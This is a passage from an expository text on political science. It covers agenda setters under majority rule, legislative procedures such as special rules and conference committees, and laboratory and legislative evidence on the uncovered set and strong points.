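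The same pattern appears with the five local projects from the previous section if member 1 makes every proposal. With one round, she passes projects 1, 2 and 3 and gains 17. With two rounds, she gets project 1 alone, which is worth 40 to her, because members 4 and 5 prefer paying for one project to paying for three. If there is no last round, members 2 and 3 reject projects 1, 2 and 3 because she would later join members 4 and 5 in cutting the list to project 1. She has to add project 4 so that members 2, 3 and 4 together can block any such cut, which reduces her gain to 4.

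Ali and colleagues prove a general version for finite lists without ties. An extra round before a known deadline never hurts the setter, and she never does better with no deadline than with a single round. Either the number of rounds makes no difference from any default, or from some default she does strictly better with two or more rounds than with one, and strictly better with one than with no deadline. In the earlier four-policy example, y is such a default, and she gets w with two or more rounds, x with one, and y with no deadline. In the example with a unanimous favourite, the number of rounds never matters, and from z she always gets x.

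Her payoff is therefore highest with several rounds and a definite end. She needs several rounds to make successive improvements, and a last round so that voters can believe she will leave the final policy alone. Diermeier and Fong point out that she would like to promise not to reopen the question, but that nobody would believe her. Ali and colleagues suggest that a setter without a natural deadline might create one, for instance by stirring up a crisis or by attaching her proposal to a bill that must pass by a certain date, such as an increase in the government debt limit.

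Voters may gain from the lack of a deadline in other ways. Diermeier and Fong consider a legislature that produces local benefits at a shared cost. In a single vote, the setter needs the support of only one of the other two members, so she ignores the cost to the third and proposes too much spending. When she can always reconsider, she has to compensate both and proposes the efficient amount.

Anesi and Seidmann also study a chair who chooses the order in which members propose, and find that only the order at the initial default affects the outcome. If nobody is indifferent between policies and only one set of policies can last, a chair who makes proposals cannot do better than by proposing last.

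### Which rules bind a setter

A legislature's rules may let a setter commit to an agenda. In the United States House of Representatives, the Committee on Rules, which works closely with the majority party's leaders, can recommend a *special rule* for a bill. A special rule is a resolution that sets the terms for considering one measure and, once the House adopts it, overrides the standing rules for that measure (Congressional Research Service, *Queen-of-the-Hill Rules in the House of Representatives*, 2015). A closed rule allows no floor amendments. A structured rule, which is much more common than an open one, allows only the amendments the committee has listed.

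A special rule can keep an unwelcome amendment off the floor, but it would not get the setter w when every voter likes x best. The House still votes on final passage, so w would have to beat the status quo, z, and z beats w. To use y as a threat, the setter would have to promise a second bill if the first one failed, but a special rule applies only to the measure it names.

The House must also adopt the rule by majority vote. Suppose the setter proposes a rule that fixes the whole agenda, and will choose proposals in real time if the House rejects it. If members look ahead, the rule passes only if a majority prefers its outcome to the one she would reach without it. At best, she gets her favourite of the outcomes that a majority prefers to that one, so the rule helps her no more than one extra round would. In the example, all three voters would reject a rule that led to w, because rejecting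 it would lead to x. A special rule can do more for her if members of the majority party support their leaders' rules out of loyalty, whatever they think of the outcome.

The Senate often sets the terms for a bill by unanimous consent. Such an agreement is harder to undo than a special rule, because changing it also requires everyone's consent. But any senator can refuse the agreement, as Shepsle and Weingast (1987) note in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*. A setter can therefore use one only for an agenda whose outcome no senator would rather block. The setter in the example could not get one for w and then y, since every voter would object.

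Shepsle and Weingast argue that congressional committees owe much of their power to a different device, the conference committee. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee negotiates a common text, which each chamber then accepts or rejects without amendment. Most conferees come from the committees that wrote the bill, so a committee that cannot control what happens to its bill on the floor can still block the result in conference.

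Suppose a majority prefers an amended version of the committee's bill to the original, but the committee likes the amended bill less than the status quo. If the amendment passed, the committee would let the bill die in conference. A member who prefers the original bill to the status quo therefore votes against the amendment, even though she likes the amended bill better. The committee needs no commitment for this, because it would want to block the amended bill. If the committee disliked the amendment but still preferred the amended bill to the status quo, members would not believe a threat to block the bill, and the amendment would pass.

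The vote on the conference report also serves as a deadline for that bill. Members cannot amend the text, although the chamber that votes first can send it back to conference. The negotiators can therefore offer a policy without members suspecting that they will revise it in the next round. But the arrangement depends partly on custom. Shepsle and Weingast acknowledge that they can point to no rule requiring the Speaker of the House to appoint members of the original committee to the conference.

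A setter who will face the same members on many bills may also be able to commit without any rule, because carrying out a threat even when it hurts her makes her next threat more believable. Shepsle and Weingast recall that when Senator James Buckley of New York tried to cut spending in a rivers and harbours bill, the only result was that his state lost a project. They doubt that punishment can explain committee power in general. Punishment works best when a committee's bills matter to many members, can be divided up by member, and come up regularly. With such a reputation, the setter in the example could threaten y without binding herself, but she would have to accept her third choice whenever the voters refused to give in.

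## Evidence from committee experiments and legislatures

Researchers have tested parts of this theory with laboratory experiments on paid volunteers and with the records of legislatures. Most of the experiments have no agenda setter, so they bear on McKelvey's claim that majority rule leads to the uncovered set under many procedures, and only indirectly on what a setter with a fixed agenda can do.

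### Committees without an agenda setter

Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott set the pattern for these experiments in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Five people choose a point on a two-dimensional map, and each earns more money the closer the final choice is to the ideal point the researcher assigned them. Members propose points and vote on them under the amendment procedure until a majority votes to stop. Members usually know only their own payoffs.

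Fiorina and Plott compared their results with 16 theories from several disciplines and rejected 12 of them. When there was a Condorcet winner, committees tended to choose a point close to it. When there was none, the outcomes still clustered, although under McKelvey's theorem, majority votes could have led anywhere. Committees playing for large payments behaved quite differently from those playing for small ones.

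Fiorina and Plott suspected that some unknown theory would explain the clustering. Nearly thirty years later, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006), in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, proposed the uncovered set as the explanation. They computed the set on a grid for the ideal points in earlier experiments and compared it with the committees' choices. In Fiorina and Plott's series without a Condorcet winner, 12 of the 15 committees had chosen a point inside the set, and one more just outside it. Across nearly a dozen five-member games, about 90% of the outcomes were inside the set.

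*The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) reports 103 sessions that the same group then ran itself. The default started outside the *Pareto set*, the set of all efficient policies. When voters care only about how far a policy is from their ideal points, this is the area enclosed by the lines that join those points. A random draw decided who could propose next, and after each vote on a proposal the members voted on whether to continue.

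In the five-member sessions, people sat at computers and could send one another unlimited anonymous messages. The two versions of the game differed in the position of one ideal point, and moving it into the middle shrank the uncovered set from 64% of the Pareto set to 18%. The 35-member sessions used pencil and paper and restricted or banned communication. The members' ideal points formed two clusters, like parties in a legislature, and a few members changed sides between the two versions.

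The table gives the results that Bianco, Kam and colleagues report in *The uncovered set and its applications*. A close miss is an outcome within one grid unit of the set.

| Game | Sessions | Outcomes inside the set | Inside or a close miss | Set's share of the Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, large set | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) | 64% |
| Five members, small set | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) | 18% |
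| 35 members, first version | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) | – |
| 35 members, second version | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) | – |

Of the 103 outcomes, 65 were inside the uncovered set and 13 were close misses. In the larger committees, fewer than half were strictly inside. The 2008 paper's conclusion that outcomes lay overwhelmingly in or near the set therefore depends a good deal on counting outcomes that were near the set but not inside it.

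### What a hit rate is worth

The share of outcomes that fall in the uncovered set means little without the size of the set, because a set that covers most of the possible outcomes will usually contain the actual one. Members rarely propose points outside the Pareto set, because for any such point there is one inside the set that everyone prefers. The fairest simple comparison is therefore with outcomes scattered evenly over the Pareto set.

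In the first game with five members, about 18 of the 28 outcomes would fall inside the uncovered set if they were scattered evenly. All 28 did, which would happen by chance about four times in a million. In the second game, only five would fall inside if scattered evenly, and 17 did. Subtracting the set's share of the area from the hit rate gives 36 percentage points for the first game and 43 for the second. By this measure, the second game is slightly stronger evidence for the uncovered set, despite its lower hit rate. Counting close misses as hits raises the hit rate but also enlarges the target, so a fair comparison would add the extra strip to the set's area.

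The sizes of the uncovered sets in the other experiments are harder to find, but data in *The Shapley–Owen Value and the Strength of Small Winsets* (Feld, Godfrey and Grofman, 2014) put upper limits on them. The paper reanalyses ten games from experiments by several teams. For each game, it gives the area of the Pareto set and the average squared distance between the points of the uncovered set and the *strong point*, which is the point with the smallest win set.

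Among all regions of a given area, a disc centred on a point has the smallest average squared distance from that point, equal to the area divided by 2π. The area of the uncovered set is therefore at most 2π times its average squared distance from the strong point. The fourth column of the table gives this upper limit as a share of the Pareto set's area, rounded up.

| Game | Area of the Pareto set | Average squared distance, uncovered set | Largest possible share | Average squared distance, outcomes inside the set |
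|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiorina and Plott | 4,647 | 128 | 18% | 64 |
| Laing and Olmsted, "Bear" | 7,875 | 853 | 69% | 323 |
| Laing and Olmsted, "Two Insiders" | 5,106 | 654 | 81% | 454 |
| Laing and Olmsted, "House" | 9,311 | 939 | 64% | 500 |
| Laing and Olmsted, "Skew Star" | 8,190 | 890 | 69% | 397 |
| McKelvey, Ordeshook and Winer | 10,845 | 1,041 | 61% | 594 |
| McKelvey and Ordeshook, "PH" | 2,753 | 281 | 65% | 93 |
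| McKelvey and Ordeshook, "PHR" | 2,763 | 290 | 66% | 100 |
| Bianco and colleagues, large set | 2,450 | 312 | 81% | 225 |
| Bianco and colleagues, small set | 1,673 | 50 | 19% | 21 |

The last two rows provide a check, because the true shares there are 64% and 18%, both below the limit. In Fiorina and Plott's game the uncovered set takes up less than a fifth of the Pareto set, so 12 hits out of 15 is a good result. In most of the other games it could take up well over half, so a 90% hit rate there is much less impressive.

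### Small win sets and fairness

The theory that outcomes scatter evenly is also easy to improve on. Any theory in which committees move towards the middle of the voters would fit better, whether or not it involves covering. Feld and colleagues propose one such theory. A point with a small win set beats most other points, so it is likely to pass when someone proposes it. Once it has passed, few proposals can replace it, and members who fail to find one will vote to stop.

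Lloyd Shapley and Guillermo Owen showed in 1989 how the size of a win set changes across a plane when voters have distance preferences. In any direction from a point x, the win set W(x) extends twice the distance from x to the median line perpendicular to that direction, provided the line lies on that side of x. The area of W(x) therefore comes from adding up squared distances over all directions, and it equals a constant plus π times the squared distance from x to a single point, called the strong point. The strong point is a weighted average of the voters' ideal points, with each voter weighted by the share of median lines that pass through her ideal point.

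With three voters, each voter's weight is proportional to the angle at that voter's corner of the triangle. On the council from the earlier examples, voter 1 is at the right angle, so has a weight of one half, while voters 2 and 3 have a quarter each. The strong point is (15, 15), and its win set has an area of about 641. The area is about 798 for the default, (20, 20), and more than 8,300 for the setter's favourite, (50, 50).

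Feld and colleagues found that the average outcome was close to the strong point in nine of the ten games. The last column of the table above also supports their finding, since in every game the outcomes inside the uncovered set were closer to the strong point, on average, than the set as a whole. The uncovered set does not explain this, because it does not distinguish between its members.

They also had complete records of the proposals in the two five-member games that Bianco's group ran. Over 28 sessions of the first game, members made 261 proposals and passed 147. Over 28 sessions of the second, they made 185 and passed 91. Members therefore typically changed the default three to five times per session before they stopped. On average, the points they proposed had smaller win sets than points in the Pareto set as a whole, those that passed had smaller ones still, and those where the committee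 stopped had the smallest.

Their third prediction did less well. Outcomes should be more spread out when the strong point has a large win set, because moving away from it then makes relatively little difference. Over the ten games, the correlation between the size of that win set and the spread of outcomes was only 0.21. It rose to 0.90 when Feld and colleagues left out two games with unusually scattered outcomes, but they chose which games to omit after seeing the results, so the higher figure is hard to rely on.

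Bower-Bir, Bianco and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting majority rule*, tested the two theories against each other. They divided each experiment's map into four slices around the strong point. If only the size of win sets matters, each slice should contain about a quarter of the outcomes, because win sets grow equally fast in every direction. If the uncovered set matters, slices with more of the set should contain more outcomes. The pooled results supported the uncovered set, and the difference was significant at the 1% level.

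This test measures only direction, however, and the uncovered set leans towards the larger cluster of ideal points. Outcomes would lean the same way if members proposed points near their own ideal points, or if a majority with similar interests stuck together. The test is evidence against the strong point as a complete explanation, but it does not show that members avoid covered policies because they are covered.

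Strategic voting is unlikely to explain the high hit rates in these experiments. Feld and colleagues point out that members who don't know one another's ideal points can't work backward from the last vote. When a majority can vote to stop, members don't even know which vote will be last. High hit rates therefore provide little evidence about whether people vote strategically.

Concern for others may also explain part of the clustering. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, kept the uncovered set in the same place while changing how fair the available policies were. This affected the results, which should not have happened if the members cared only about their own earnings, and Sauermann concludes that the results overwhelmingly support fairness as an explanation. A fair division between five people often lies near the middle of their ideal points, where the uncovered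 set usually is too, so most earlier experiments could not separate the two explanations.

Sauermann's earlier experiment, *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), casts some doubt even on the best-established result. It used two sets of ideal points from Fiorina and Plott, and each committee made a series of decisions while its members' preferences stayed the same. Over time, the committees' choices moved away from the Condorcet winner where there was one. Experiments in which a committee decides only once may therefore not be a good guide to legislatures, whose members make many decisions together.

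None of this evidence tests Shepsle and Weingast's bound. A default covers only policies that are farther than it is from the centre of the yolk. In the sessions that began outside the Pareto set, the default was far from that centre, so a setter with a fixed agenda could have reached nearly any efficient policy. To test the bound, an experiment would have to start near the centre and let one person control the agenda.

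### Experiments with controlled agendas

Charles Plott and Michael Levine first studied how the writer of an agenda can influence a vote outside the laboratory, when a large flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Levine was on the committee that drew up the agenda, and he and Plott designed one that would lead to the fleet he wanted. The members chose that fleet.

In their 1978 article *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine used similar agendas with paid subjects. Each vote split the remaining options into two groups, and the majority decided which group to keep. Their model assumes that voters use simple rules, such as choosing the group that contains their favourite or avoiding the group that contains their least favourite. The agendas mostly produced the intended outcomes. The experiments test whether the order of votes can lead people who do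 not look ahead, as McKelvey's chains assume. They provide little evidence about strategic voters, because the subjects knew too little about each other's preferences to predict later votes.

Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt tested foresight more directly in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (1989). Their committees voted in two stages, and some members could gain by voting against their immediate preference in the first. Members voted sincerely when their committee first met, even if they knew one another's preferences, and began to vote strategically only after the committee had gone through the same agenda with the same preferences several times.

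This matters for both kinds of setter. A setter facing inexperienced voters may be able to lead them along a cycle with a list that experienced voters would see through, such as y, x, w in the first four-policy example. Legislators have much more experience than laboratory subjects but seldom vote on the same options twice, so it is unclear whether they resemble experienced or inexperienced voters.

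Rick Wilson's 1986 experiments, *Forward and Backward Agenda Procedures*, concern a different part of the theory, the status quo's position in the voting order. The limit on a backward agenda holds as long as people choose the option they prefer in the final vote, whereas the outcome of a forward agenda also depends on how far ahead they look. Comparing the two can therefore test whether rules limit outcomes when preferences stay the same.

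A chair can also benefit from controlling when voting stops. In committees of five with ideal points from Fiorina and Plott's experiments, a chair who alone decided when to adjourn got outcomes more favourable to herself than under a majority vote to adjourn or a fixed time limit. Voting could also last more than three times as many rounds. She needs no commitment, because she can wait until the default suits her and then end the session. The real-time setter in Ali and colleagues' model gains similarly from a definite end, but also makes all the proposals.

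### The uncovered sets of real legislatures

Researchers can assign ideal points in a laboratory, but they have to estimate them for a legislature. In 2004, Bianco and colleagues mapped the uncovered set of the House of Representatives to find which outcomes the members' preferences would allow. Their map depends on positions estimated from recorded votes.

The usual statistical method for estimating members' positions treats each vote as a choice between two points in a space with one or two dimensions. It assumes that each member usually votes for the closer point but sometimes makes a random error, and it finds the positions that make the observed votes most likely. Two members who nearly always vote together end up close to each other.

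Such estimates are a useful baseline in the dispute about parties in Congress. John Aldrich and David Rohde argue that majority party leaders use the agenda to pull policy their way. Keith Krehbiel argues that the majority party seems powerful mainly because it has more votes. An outcome that favours the majority party cannot settle the question, since the uncovered set also leans towards the larger party when the parties are far apart. In *Uncovering Evidence of Conditional Party Government*, Bianco and Sened (2005) use the uncovered set to estimate what would have happened without agenda control in both Congress and the state legislatures.

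Bianco and colleagues describe a test from the US Senate's 1974 debate on a bill to renew federal aid to schools. The two issues were how far to go with racial integration, including busing, and how much the federal government should do. Democrats controlled the Senate, and their leaders' original bill was liberal on both issues. The estimated uncovered set of the whole Senate was small and lay well to the conservative side of the bill on race. A series of amendments then moved the bill to a final position inside this set but outside the uncovered set of the Democrats alone.

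This is evidence against strong control by the majority's leaders in that debate. It is weaker evidence for the uncovered set, because another theory makes a similar prediction. Ending a Senate filibuster then took two-thirds of the senators voting. Under such a rule, there is usually a sizeable area of policies that no two-thirds majority would replace, and in 1974 this area overlapped much of the uncovered set. Bianco and colleagues reject this alternative because senators would have had little reason to offer so many amendments if the bill had been hard to change. But amendments needed only a simple majority, so senators could have amended the bill freely and still needed two-thirds of the votes to end the debate.

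The group reports the same pattern in all three Senate debates it has studied. Policy moved quickly from the status quo into the uncovered set, and the final deal was always inside it. Three debates are a small sample, and researchers chose the two main issues separately for each one.

A second application concerns Israel, which in 1996 began to elect its prime minister directly while still electing the 120-member Knesset by proportional representation. Supporters hoped the reform would strengthen the large parties. Critics expected people to vote for a major candidate for prime minister and a small party for the Knesset.

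The data came from surveys in which a sample of voters answered questions about security and religion, and experts answered the same questions as if they were leaders of each party. Before the reform, the Labor Party's position was a Condorcet winner among the parties in the Knesset, so the Knesset's uncovered set was a single point. After the 1996 election that set was much larger, while the uncovered set for the voters had hardly changed. Bianco and colleagues see the larger set as a cause of the instability that led the Knesset to abandon the reform. A single comparison before and after an election cannot rule out other causes, but it shows that new voting rules can change the uncovered set even when the voters stay much the same.

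### How estimates shape the result

Miller notes that small shifts in the sizes of the parties can move the uncovered set. Errors in the estimated positions of members near the gap between the parties can have the same effect. Recomputing the set for many plausible combinations of positions is a partial remedy, and the 1974 map uses this approach to show how the boundary varies with the uncertainty in the senators' ideal points. Interest group ratings are also a problem because the scores are usually whole numbers, so several members may appear to have exactly the same position on an issue, which can distort the shape of the set.

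The method also assumes that members vote sincerely, or nearly so. In the first four-policy example, voter 1 likes z best but votes for x against z, because keeping z would lead to y. A statistician who treats this vote as sincere would place voter 1 closer to x than to z. The theory that makes the uncovered set relevant to fixed agendas thus predicts votes that would distort the usual estimates of the set. How much this matters depends on how often members vote strategically, which is hard to tell from recorded votes alone.

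Which issues are chosen, and how much weight each one gets, can matter even more. On the council, the default (20, 20) covers the setter's favourite, (50, 50), so no fixed agenda leads there. This result assumes that voters care equally about a gap of one million on roads and on schools. Suppose instead that a squared gap on schools counts half as much as one on roads. The table gives each voter's weighted squared distance from three policies. A voter prefers the policy with the smaller number.

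| Policy (roads, schools) | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (20, 20) | 600 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Setter's favourite (50, 50) | 3,750 | 1,350 | 2,550 |
| Second proposal (20, −19) | 580.5 | 1,780.5 | 3,520.5 |

The setter now announces (50, 50) and then (20, −19). If the default survives the first vote, voters 1 and 2 will replace it with (20, −19). If (50, 50) passes, voters 2 and 3 will keep it in the second vote, because both prefer it to (20, −19). The first vote is therefore a choice between (50, 50) and (20, −19), and voters 2 and 3 pass (50, 50). The default no longer covers the setter's favourite, although no ideal point has moved.

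A researcher who assumed equal weights would conclude that a committed setter facing strategic voters could not have produced this outcome, and might attribute it to a different kind of agenda control. Researchers could make the same mistake about any legislature, because they cannot observe the weights directly. Leaving out an issue gives it a weight of zero. Since adding a third issue can greatly increase the power of a real-time setter, a two-dimensional map may make her look more constrained than she is.

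### What committee chairs gain

Other evidence measures what people gain from controlling an agenda, without using ideal points. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler's *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016) compares the same member of Congress's earmarks, which are items of federal spending that members direct to particular projects, before and after a change of committee position. This removes lasting differences between members, such as the needs of their districts.

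A seat on most committees brought a member little extra money. The chairs of the House and Senate Appropriations subcommittees, known as "cardinals", were an exception, and their earmarks increased when they took the chair. This suggests that the power lies less with the committee as a group than with its chair, as one would expect if the power comes from deciding what reaches a vote.

Alexander Fouirnaies, in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (2018), used campaign contributions in US state legislatures to measure how much interest groups value a legislator's control over the agenda. These groups gave more to legislators who became agenda setters, for example by becoming committee chairs. The donors presumably expect something in return, but their contributions reflect what they think the position is worth, not what the chair delivers. Donors may also pay for access or information, or to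 stop a bill, none of which requires a carefully chosen sequence of votes.

Neither study can distinguish a setter who commits to a fixed agenda from one who chooses each proposal as the votes unfold. A chair usually has some of both powers, since she may be able to bind herself through a formal rule for one bill and wait to see what happens before introducing the next. She also gains from the power to block bills, which she would have under either kind of agenda. Berry and Fowler's earmarks and Fouirnaies's contributions measure the combined value of all these powers.

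Records of individual votes would only partly help to distinguish a setter who commits to a list of proposals from one who chooses each proposal in real time. A committed setter may include a proposal that serves only as a threat, and it fails when it comes up after the policy she wants has passed. A real-time setter has no reason to offer a proposal that will lose, so a record of one proposal passing and the next failing would suggest commitment. But once the first proposal has passed, the committed setter can usually drop the threat without changing the outcome, and the record will then contain only one vote. The main difference between the two setters is what each would have proposed if that vote had failed, and no legislative record contains this.

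An experiment could compare a setter who must follow a fixed agenda with one who chooses each proposal in real time, because the researcher can control whether the setter is bound and can run the same votes many times. No such experiment appears to exist, although the theory of the real-time setter has been in print since 2023.

The two four-policy examples, with z as the default, would make a natural design. With three rounds, the theory gives the following outcomes.

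| Example | Fixed agenda, strategic voters | Real-time agenda, strategic voters | Either agenda, sincere voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | x | w | w |
| Example with a unanimous favourite | w | x | w |

If the voters look ahead, commitment hurts the setter in the first example and helps her in the second, so a general tendency to favor the setter's proposals could not explain both results. If they vote sincerely, she can get w in every case by proposing y, then x if necessary, and then w, so both kinds of agenda produce the same outcome. Given what Eckel and Holt found, the committees would probably have to vote several times with the same preferences before any difference appeared.
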